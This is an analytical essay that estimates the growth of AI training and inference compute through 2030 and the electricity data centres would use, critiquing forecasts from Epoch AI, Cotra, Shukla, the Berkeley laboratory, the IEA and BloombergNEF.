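| Growth a year from 2025 | Largest run in mid-2030 (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (trend since 2020) | 1.6 × 10^30 | 450 million |
| 4 times (trend of the past decade) | 5 × 10^29 | 150 million |
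| 2.5 times (recent growth in chip supply) | 5 × 10^28 | 14 million |

The top row looks too high. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024. Colossus 1 began with about 100,000 H100s, so if the trend continues, the largest site will have about 100 million H100-equivalents in mid-2030. The fivefold path would need more than four such sites working on a single model.

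Chip supply is the other difficulty with the simple extrapolation. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the chips sold grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles each year and is 32 times as large after five years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still have room to expand their share, since other firms hold most of the chips. Within a few years, though, the leading companies may hold a much larger share. They could then grow only about as fast as world chip production, and investment in AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. A largest run of 5 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^29 in 2030, or 100 to 1,000 times Grok 4, therefore seems a better guess than the simple extrapolation.

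Data could also be a constraint. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10^28 floating-point operations would use about 400 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times as many as Chinchilla did. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, suggests that companies may get past a shortage by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, still lists data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

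However, the same amount of compute achieves more every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for better algorithms, then round the product, 11.25, down to 10. Better algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by 243 over five years, so a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations in 2030 might do what would have taken about 10^31 with the methods of 2025.

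### Starting from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing advanced AI would need. She started from the human brain, the one system known to have general intelligence. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would probably match what the brain does, with 10^15 as a middle figure. A crude version of the calculation multiplies 10^14 connections between nerve cells by one signal a second through each and ten operations to imitate each signal, which gives 10^15 operations a second.

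A person of about 30 has lived for 10^9 seconds. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and takes that long to learn to be a competent adult, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much and did not produce AGI, so this estimate was too low for the methods of 2025. Cotra had expected it to be too low, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and she gave it little weight. At the other extreme, she estimated the computing done by every nervous system in the history of evolution at about 10^41 FLOP.

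Her main estimates fell between these. She assumed a neural network that did about as much computing per second as a brain, and used scaling laws to estimate how much experience it would need. The amount of computing needed for training depended heavily on how long the network had to act before anyone could tell whether it had done well. Training needed fairly little computing if that took a second, but each lesson needed about 30 million times as much if it took a year.

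Two of Cotra's assumptions have held up poorly. The first was that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, which would have cut the requirement by a factor of four to eight between 2020 and 2026. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues use, the cut is about 700-fold. The second was about the length of each lesson, meaning how long a model works before it gets feedback. Language models get feedback one token at a time, yet they have learned to do tasks that take hours. In 2022 Cotra gave more weight to short lessons. She also set a lower threshold for the AI's abilities, reasoning that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. Her median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040.

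I would still use the brain estimates only as a rough check. They span 17 powers of ten, so the forecast depends largely on how much weight the forecaster gives each one. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the core assumptions of compute-based forecasts, as happens with climate models, and the error over algorithms is a good reason to do so.

### A test that stops at 100%

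In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the physicist Hemant Shukla argues that scaling already brings diminishing returns and that scale alone will not lead to AGI. He plots models' training compute against their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. His S-shaped curve reaches 90%, which he treats as a stand-in for AGI, at about 10^25 FLOP, and levels off near 95%. Going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times as much compute.

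Companies passed 10^25 FLOP some time ago. Grok 4 used 50 times that amount, about nine times what the curve requires for a score of 95%. If 90% on MMLU-Pro meant AGI, AGI would have arrived by 2025. Shukla doesn't believe it has arrived either, so his result is evidence against using MMLU-Pro as a proxy for AGI and can't be used to estimate how much compute AGI needs.

Test scores would flatten even if ability kept improving at a steady rate. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a right answer. A model that starts at even odds then scores 50%, 75%, 90%, 96% and 99%. The odds triple at each step, but the gain shrinks from 25 points to about 2. Scores on any test with a maximum level off this way near the top, and a few errors in the answer key make them level off sooner. Going from 90% to 95% halves the model's errors, which matters a good deal to someone who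 relies on it for a long chain of steps.

The fit also has problems. The curve is based on two anchor models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. Shukla puts Llama's training compute at 10^24 FLOP, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude. Shukla uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann's formula that is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.15, and using the larger number makes the curve flatten too early. His estimates of the gain from ten times more compute are also inconsistent. In one passage the gain is one to two percentage points, and in another it falls from 12 points to three and then to less than one.

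A measure without a ceiling would be a fairer test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and relies on the harder ones as models reach top scores on the easier ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A year later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

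This refutes the claim that ability has hit a wall, but it doesn't rule out diminishing returns, because the index tracks progress per year and companies were multiplying their compute every year. They also changed how they used it. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to solve problems after their initial training and work through intermediate steps before they answer. Shukla himself recommends "making models think" as a way past the wall. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to progress, but it counts compute for inference as well as training. So part of the disagreement is over whether longer thinking is an alternative to scaling or a form of it. Bengio and colleagues report that larger initial training runs still improve models too.

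### How many copies a million chips could run

Once a model exists, generating a token takes about two operations for every parameter it uses. The compute for a workforce of copies is then:

copies × tokens per second × operations per token

Dividing the available computing by the last two terms gives the number of copies. The example below uses a million H100s and an invented model of plausible size. The chip's memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

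| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Peak speed of each chip | 10^15 operations a second |
| Memory of each chip | 80 GB, read at 3.35 TB a second |
| Size of the model | 1 trillion parameters of one byte each |
| Parameters used for each token | 100 billion, so 2 × 10^11 operations |
| Speed of each copy | 50 tokens a second, without pauses |
| Working memory of each copy | 5 GB |
| Chips sharing one set of parameters | 64 |

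A million chips do 10^21 operations a second. Each copy needs 10^13 operations a second (50 × 2 × 10^11), so the chips could run 100 million copies at once if arithmetic were the only limit.

The speed at which chips can read memory allows far fewer copies. For every token, the chips have to read the model and each copy's working memory, which holds what that copy has read and written so far. At 50 tokens a second, a group of 64 chips can read about 4.3 TB in the time available for each token. The model takes up 1 TB of this, leaving 3.3 TB, enough for about 650 copies. A million chips make up 15,625 such groups, so they can run about 10 million copies in total, using only a tenth of their arithmetic speed. The real number would be lower still, because the example leaves out delays between chips and the work of reading new documents.

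Fifty tokens per second is around 37 words per second, so each copy would write some 15 times faster than a person talks. That fits Amodei's description of millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His method of reusing the training cluster also works, since the 145,000 chips in the Grok 4 estimate could run about 1.5 million copies. But powerful AI may need a bigger model. If it used ten times as many parameters per token, the arithmetic limit would fall from 100 million copies to 10 million, even if no chips stood idle.

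Long jobs also need more hardware. An agent that keeps ten times as much material in context needs 50 GB of working memory, so a million chips can run only about a million copies. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such jobs now dominate the traffic at companies that serve models, and its benchmark allows for a million tokens at once.

H100-equivalents can be a misleading unit here. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, but its memory is larger and faster. A million H200s could run about 16 million copies in the example. For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the usual count of operations.

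Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the whole industry's chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. They used projected shipments of high-speed memory, the scarcest component, to work out how many chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

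With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, so the choice of model changes the result by a factor of more than ten. These figures also count agents' hours, including hours from agents that get stuck and produce little of value.

### Paying for every answer

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that longer reasoning makes the economics of AI worse. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises his argument. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference with every request. If harder problems take more thinking, the company pays for that extra thinking each time someone asks it to solve one. Running a workforce of AI copies that each think ten times as much takes ten times the compute, while a tenfold larger training run is a single expense.

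Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepted the logic but disputed the assumption that the cost of a given answer stays constant. If that cost falls by a factor of five to ten each year, then in three to four years an answer that needs 1,000 times more thinking than usual would cost what an ordinary one costs now.

In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Epoch's Ben Cottier described models that do better the more one spends on running them, even as the price of any fixed level of performance drops quickly. People who want last year's level of performance benefit from the drop, but those who always want the best available may not. If the hardest useful work takes ten times more reasoning each year and the price falls fivefold, the bill doubles every year. If the price falls thirteenfold, the bill shrinks by about a quarter each year.

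Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls 13-fold a year on average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest such cost over time on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They highlight GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, on which a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a drop of roughly 80-fold a year and much faster than the average.

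The rate at which costs fall varies widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates ranging from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. One study it cites found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024. This gives some support to Ord's argument, which is about hard problems.

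Price is also a poor measure of compute. Prices fall when a model needs fewer operations, but also when companies compete, chips get cheaper or engineers find better ways to serve the model. Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that the underlying cost falls fourfold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves roughly threefold for algorithms. A planner estimating how many chips a fixed job will need next year should therefore divide today's number by about three, because dividing by 13 would leave far too few.

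### Supply and demand

The supply of chips is growing at a similar pace. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023. Capacity to run agents has grown faster. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts its growth at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity over the same period. The gap comes mostly from newer chips with better memory, as in the H200 example.

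If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for each task to a third, the world could do perhaps 14 times as much of today's AI work after a year. This is an upper estimate, because some of the savings may be counted twice.

Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. People ask for more answers as answers get cheaper, and some uses have no natural limit. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, in which attackers and defenders each have a reason to use more AI whenever the other side does. They also say that much of the new compute could go to AI research instead of serving models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that researchers use at OpenAI has recently doubled about once a month. At that rate it would grow 4,096-fold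 in a year, so the growth has to slow down soon.

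## How much electricity that computing would use

Getting from chips to electricity takes two calculations. The first gives the power a site draws:

facility power = number of chips × watts per chip × site overhead

The second gives the energy the site uses in a year:

energy = facility power × average load × 8,760 hours

The watts per chip include the chip's share of the memory, processors and network equipment around it. Overhead is mostly cooling and losses in the wiring. Engineers express it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Average load is the share of full power that the site draws, on average, over the year.

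Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements to estimate that OpenAI's Texas site has 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 1.019 million H100-equivalents, or about 810 watts per H100-equivalent. The site uses Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips, so 810 watts is not what any actual chip there draws. Epoch AI thinks the first of the site's eight buildings holds about 50,000 of these chips and draws 103 MW. That works out to about 2,060 watts for each chip and the equipment around it, and each chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s.

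Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American AI sites had an average PUE, the ratio of a site's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, of 1.145 in 2024. At that ratio, Abilene would draw about 940 MW in total, including overhead.

Altman told OpenAI's staff in 2025 that he wanted 250 GW of capacity by 2033. At Abilene's 810 watts per H100-equivalent, 250 GW of IT power would run about 310 million H100-equivalents, or 300 sites of Abilene's size. If the 250 GW also had to cover cooling, the number would fall to 270 million. Better chips would raise it substantially. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year in the computing that leading AI chips do. If computing per watt improved at that rate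 for seven years, 250 GW of new chips in 2033 would amount to nearly two billion H100-equivalents.

### A third of the peak, half of the energy

Running 250 GW of computing at full load all year would use 2,190 TWh. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, which implies a national total of about 4,085 TWh. The computing would therefore use 54% as much electricity as the whole country did in 2024. Its share of peak demand would be smaller, because 250 GW is 33% of the highest hourly demand in the mainland states in July 2025, which was about 759 GW.

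Both fractions are correct. They differ because utilities build the grid for the hottest summer afternoons, and much of it is idle on a mild April night. The year's 4,085 TWh averages 466 GW, which is 61% of the peak. Data centres at full load would draw the same power in April as in July, so they would take a larger share of the year's energy than of the peak. The two fractions would match only if the data centres also averaged 61% of their own peak load.

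Data centres' share of peak demand is the better guide to how many power stations and lines the country would need, and their share of yearly consumption to fuel use and emissions. The two are easily confused. ESG Post's *US data centre power demand could quadruple by 2035, BloombergNEF warns* reports the Berkeley laboratory as estimating that data centres could reach 12% of peak demand by 2028, but the laboratory's 12% was a share of yearly consumption.

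Full load is also an extreme assumption. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power from its utilisation and its idle power, which they assume is 20% of its rated maximum. They assume 80% utilisation for training servers but only 20% for inference servers by 2030, because a company needs enough machines for its busiest hour and many of them are mostly idle at other times. If a fully utilised server draws its rated maximum, training servers average 84% of that maximum and inference servers 36%.

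| Average load on 250 GW | Energy in a year | Share of US consumption in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,190 TWh | 54% |
| 84% (training servers) | 1,840 TWh | 45% |
| 61% (same as the US grid) | 1,340 TWh | 33% |
| 36% (inference servers) | 790 TWh | 19% |

The low figure of 20% for inference is hard to reconcile with the shortage of computing that Sevilla found in May. A company short of chips has a strong reason to use them for training when demand is low, or for agents that work while their users sleep. Smith and colleagues got the figure from industry experts and say that nobody has published data to verify it.

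### What one request uses

In 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), and Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. A 1,000-watt microwave oven uses either amount in about a second. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, which at 0.34 Wh each would need an average of 35 MW, about 4% of Abilene's IT power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today.

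Short chats therefore can't account for the gigawatts that AI companies want. Some of the remaining power goes to training, research and spare capacity, which per-query figures may leave out, and some goes to longer jobs. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published measurements and estimates, shows how much energy use varies with the task.

| Task | Reference figure (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Equivalent in short answers |
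|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 9 |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |
| One coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 | 940 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 6,300 |

The figures for agents are much less certain than those for chat. *TokWatt* has 33 estimates for the short answer but only one for the delegated task and three for the coding session, and the top of the session's range is 29 times the bottom. Even at the bottom of that range, a coding session uses more electricity than 100 short answers.

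Agents use so much electricity because they take many steps and include a long record of their earlier work in each one. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives figures from GitHub's Copilot coding agent, where the median request has 68,000 tokens of context, compared with about 1,000 for a chat, and the agent writes only 247 tokens in response. About 63,000 of the 68,000 come from a cache, which stores results from earlier steps so that the chips can read them back instead of processing those tokens again. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that tokens read from a cache made up 94.8% of all tokens in its sample of coding work. An estimate that assumed every token used the same amount of energy would therefore be badly wrong.

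Records of agents' work can also be incomplete. An agent often hands part of a job to subagents, and *Re-Reading Is Not Free* found that the main agent's records understated the subagents' tokens tenfold because they included only each subagent's last call. Measuring the hardware directly avoids this problem but can leave out part of the machine. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) ran a small open model on 50 software tasks and measured the whole server, which drew 1,406 watts on average. Readings from the graphics chips alone missed about 44% of the server's energy use.

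AI agents also use energy on tasks they get wrong. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), the model Mistral Small finished every task in a test but got only 76% of them right. Dividing its energy use by the number of correct tasks instead of finished ones raises the energy per task by nearly a third. The increase would be larger for harder work, where agents fail more often.

Even heavy use of coding agents would take far less power than a target like 250 GW. If each of America's 100 million knowledge workers used agents as heavily as the developers in *TokWatt*, for 250 days a year, the total would be 54 TWh, or 1.3% of the country's electricity. Demand on Altman's scale would require something closer to Amodei's millions of copies, running day and night whether or not a person is waiting for them. If a million H100-equivalents can run ten million copies of a large model, each copy draws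 about 81 watts, and 250 GW would power about three billion of them. If the copies had long working memories, each would draw about 810 watts, and 250 GW would power about 300 million.

### The largest training runs

A training run draws its power at one site, or a few, for several months. S&P Global reported in August 2025 that training a leading model took about 100 to 150 MW. Epoch AI, working with the electricity industry's research institute EPRI, projected that the largest single runs of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 GW. Starting from 125 MW in 2025, power would have to double every year to reach 4 GW by 2030, or grow 2.6-fold every year to reach 16 GW.

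The projection fits the computing estimates fairly well. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030 would need about 14 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. At 810 watts each, as at Abilene, they would draw 11 GW. If chips' energy efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year for four more years, each H100-equivalent will need about 280 watts and the run about 4 GW. Even at that efficiency, a run ten times as large would need over 40 GW, well beyond Epoch AI's range. With 16 GW, a company could do about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, or complete the larger run in about eight and a half months.

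One site might be able to supply this. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A site of Abilene's present size, growing at that rate, would pass 4 GW in late 2028 and reach 16 GW around mid-2030. Epoch AI had earlier projected, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, that single campuses would reach only 1 to 5 GW by 2030, but estimated that a training run spread over several regions could draw 2 to 45 GW in total.

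A run at 16 GW for 100 days uses 38 TWh, less than 1% of the electricity the United States uses in a year. The utility will find it harder to supply 16 GW of power than that total amount of energy, and the company will want to keep using the chips for other work after the run ends.

### Counting servers or counting requests

Forecasts of total electricity demand are either bottom-up or top-down. A bottom-up forecast estimates how much power the equipment that manufacturers expect to ship will draw. A top-down forecast starts with the power that developers have requested from utilities, or with the projects they have announced, and subtracts what the forecaster expects will not be built.

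Smith and colleagues estimate the electricity use of American data centres from the equipment in them. They start with market researchers' forecast that yearly shipments of AI chips to these data centres will rise from about seven million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. Assuming that each chip runs for five years, they add up the chips in use and multiply by their average power. They then add ordinary servers, storage, networks and cooling. The total is 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the electricity the country is expected to use that year. AI servers account for 55% of the 649 TWh.

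| Change in assumption | US data centres in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None (reference case) | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh |
| Inference servers work harder and draw more when idle | 782 TWh |
| Everything low, or everything high | 521 or 843 TWh |

Changing the assumption about inference affects the estimate more than any other single change, and current shortages call that assumption into question. Chip shipments are also uncertain. Between editions of the market data, expected shipments for 2030 fell by as much as half while expected revenue rose, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. The laboratory also counts every custom AI chip in the world as if its owner had installed it in the United States, because it lacks data on where the chips go.

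The IEA also counts servers, but for the whole world. It estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and that use at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. It expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, with use at AI-focused sites tripling. A year earlier, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* had projected 945 TWh. Companies announced many projects in the meantime, but the agency thinks shortages of memory chips, grid equipment and finance make the more aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely.

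Smith and colleagues' projection for the United States is hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection for the world. Smith and colleagues' growth rate implies that the United States used about 234 TWh in 2025, roughly half of the IEA's world total. By 2030, their reference case for the United States is 68% of the IEA's world total. The American share could rise that far, but only if use in the rest of the world grew by just 50 TWh or so in five years. In 2025, the IEA estimated that the United States would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues, who use the same method as the IEA, attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments.

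Forecasts are harder to compare when some are in terawatt-hours and others in gigawatts. The laboratory's 649 TWh for 2030 is an average draw of 74 GW. Operators request much more grid capacity than their data centres use, to allow for breakdowns and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use half of their grid connections on average, so they would need 148 GW of connections in 2030. The same method gives about 44 GW for 2024, whereas Utility Dive cites an estimate of 25 GW of operating data centres in that year. Differences in what forecasters mean by a gigawatt can account for much of such a gap.

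Top-down forecasts have a different weakness. Requesting power costs developers little, so they may apply to several utilities for a single project, and each utility then counts it. ESG Post reports that the consultancy Grid Strategies considered the utilities' forecast of 90 GW of new data-centre load by 2030 "likely overstated" and thought 65 GW more plausible. Some requests are also not serious. After an Ohio utility introduced a tariff that committed large customers to pay, its pipeline of requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026).

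The supply of chips is another check on such forecasts. London Economics International argued in July 2025 that meeting the American projections for 2030 would take 90% of the world's chip output, which it called "unrealistic". That objection has weakened, because Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* reports that by July 2026 BloombergNEF found more than enough chip manufacturing under way to meet demand.

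### A forecast that rose two and a half times

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, bases its forecasts for American data centres mainly on projects that developers have announced. In April 2025 it expected 78 GW in 2035. It raised this to 106 GW in December, as Marshall reported in *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* (2025). This was still lower than the forecasts of Goldman Sachs, Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). In July 2026 the firm raised its 2035 forecast again, to 194 GW, and its 2030 forecast to 118 GW, in *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026).

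These figures are for installed capacity, though the press usually calls them demand. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) equates the 194 GW with a fifth of the country's electricity. At full load, 194 GW would use 1,700 TWh a year, or 31% of all the electricity expected in 2030. To use a fifth, the sites would have to run at about two-thirds of capacity, or somewhat more if total consumption keeps growing after 2030. Differences in load could also reconcile BloombergNEF's 118 GW for 2030 with the laboratory's 148 GW, since 118 GW at an average load of 63% would use the same 649 TWh.

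A forecast that rises two and a half times in 15 months either was much too low at the start or is much too high now. The reasons given for the increases don't show which is true. Early-stage projects drove most of the December increase, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025). BloombergNEF says the biggest reason for the July increase was that the announced pipeline grew by a further 101 GW. These announcements are evidence about 2035 if developers can build the projects, but they may mostly reflect hopes that developers share with their rivals.

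BloombergNEF also estimated an independent upper limit from expected sales of AI chips. If nothing else held construction back, those chips would lead to 207 GW of new American capacity between 2023 and 2033, 63 GW more than the firm expects developers to build. The firm presents this figure as a scenario, but it is described as demand in the headline of Walton (2026), *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*.

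In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, Shane Greenstein (2026) objects to a similar mistake. An economics paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh worked out how companies might finance 188 GW of American data centres by 2032, at an average cost of 3.2% of GDP. People online then repeated the figure as a prediction, although the 188 GW comes from a scenario in the paper's appendix. Greenstein says a forecast would have to account for prices, bottlenecks and politics, and give probabilities for several outcomes. He finds about half of the 3.2% plausible.

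BloombergNEF's figures support him on the distinction. Subtracting the 63 GW gap from the chip-based 207 GW leaves about 144 GW by 2033, well short of 188 GW by 2032. The figures give less support to his figure of half. If cost rises in proportion to capacity, half would mean about 94 GW by 2032, but BloombergNEF expects 118 GW to be running by 2030.

### The forecasts of 1999

Forecasters have badly overestimated computing's electricity use before. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and that half of the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory checked the estimate of current use and found it about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had assumed, for instance, that a typical computer and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts, several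 times the true figure.

The decade passed and the half never came. Estimates that Smith and colleagues collect put American data centres at 60 to 80 TWh in about 2017, no more than 2% of the country's electricity. (Huber and Mills had also counted office and home computers, but those don't come close to making up the difference.)

Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2020 that the work done by the world's data centres rose about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose by only 6%. Energy use grew so little because chips improved, companies ran several jobs on one server instead of leaving many nearly idle, and they moved work from small server rooms to large sites with much better cooling.

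Koomey's criticism of the 1999 estimate still applies to any forecast that starts from a wrong figure for current electricity use, but it applies less to today's forecasts because their starting figures are better supported. Several organisations using different methods agree that American data centres used roughly 150 to 200 TWh in 2023, and Smith and colleagues base their more recent figures on equipment that manufacturers have shipped.

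The savings that Masanet and colleagues found will also be hard to repeat. A company can move out of an inefficient server room only once, and AI sites already have a PUE of about 1.145, so removing all their overhead would cut their electricity use by less than 13%. Computing is also growing faster. The earlier 6.5-fold growth over eight years averaged 26% a year, while Li estimated that raw AI computing capacity grew by 160% in the year to mid-2026. As one would expect, electricity use is rising. Smith and colleagues find that American data centres used 14% more in 2024 than in 2023, and they estimate further growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026.

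The 1999 case shows that a ten-year extrapolation is unreliable when nobody knows which energy savings will emerge. That is a reason for caution about the figure of 194 GW in 2035, but a much weaker reason to doubt that electricity use will rise steeply over the next two or three years, since many of the chips are already on order.

### Efficiency against rising use

The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than for any other use of energy on record. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If both figures held across all these centres, the centres did about 15 times as much work in 2025 as in 2024.

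That growth came partly from more people using AI and partly from people asking for heavier work. Moving from short answers to delegated tasks multiplies the energy used per request by about 440, which cancels more than two and a half years of tenfold annual improvement. Lower prices encourage this move. *Energy per Successful Goal* gives the example of Uber, which paid half as much per token after a year but used 450% more tokens, so its bill rose to 2.75 times what it had been.

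Economists call this a rebound, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the whole saving. Kim and colleagues model the contest with a short equation:

E = S × γ

Electricity use falls when the energy needed per operation falls faster than demand for computing rises. In Kim and colleagues' model of the United States, AI uses about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050 if the energy per operation stays fixed. Changing how strongly demand grows with income can raise the result by about 150%, while changing how strongly users respond to price moves it by less than 5%. If chips keep improving quickly until 2035, electricity use drops so low that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible.

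This happens because demand grows so slowly in the model. The model ties computing to national income, so with γ fixed, computing grows by about 3.5% a year as electricity use rises from 420 to 830 TWh over twenty years. Real computing capacity has been growing by more than that every two weeks. The equation is sound and the finding about price is useful, but the model is little help in predicting when efficiency gains might outpace growth in computing.

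Electricity costs little compared with the data center itself, which explains the finding about price. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion to build and equip. At an illustrative $60 a megawatt-hour, a year of electricity for the site would cost about $500 million. A company that has spent so much on chips will not switch them off to save on power, and it would pay twice as much for electricity if that got the site running sooner.

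While chips are scarce, companies also have little reason to turn efficiency into lower consumption. If a better algorithm let OpenAI serve the same customers with a third of its machines, it would use the rest for longer tasks, new customers or the next model, and its data center at Abilene would use much the same amount of electricity. Total electricity use then depends on how many chips manufacturers can ship and utilities can power, and only improvements in computing per watt change how much computing a given supply of electricity can support. Computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year and computing per watt 1.3-fold, which would double the power that AI chips draw every year.

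Efficiency gains could still outpace demand later. If customers ran out of work worth paying for, a company that could do its existing work with a third of its machines would stop buying new ones, and electricity use would level off as it did in the 2010s. The IEA sees more room for growth after 2030 than before, once manufacturers have had time to expand. That expectation depends on people finding new work for agents at least as fast as engineers make the agents cheaper to run.

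## From announced to operating data centres

The same gigawatt of computing can be reported three times: when a company announces it, when somebody signs a contract for it, and when the machines start running. Years can pass between announcement and operation, and many projects never get past the announcement. For OpenAI, figures exist for every stage. Altman told his staff he wanted 250 GW by 2033, and the company told investors it planned 30 GW by 2030. By April 2026 it had signed contracts for 10 GW in the United States. In 2025 it had about 1.9 GW in use.

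### Ten gigawatts under contract

In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture to build data centres. OpenAI committed to securing 10 GW of capacity in the United States by 2029. On 29 April 2026 it said it had already passed this milestone, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. OpenAI counted capacity as secured once it had signed for it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Two of the latest three gigawatts came from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, which also reports that OpenAI had turned down an expansion in Texas, paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a site in Norway.

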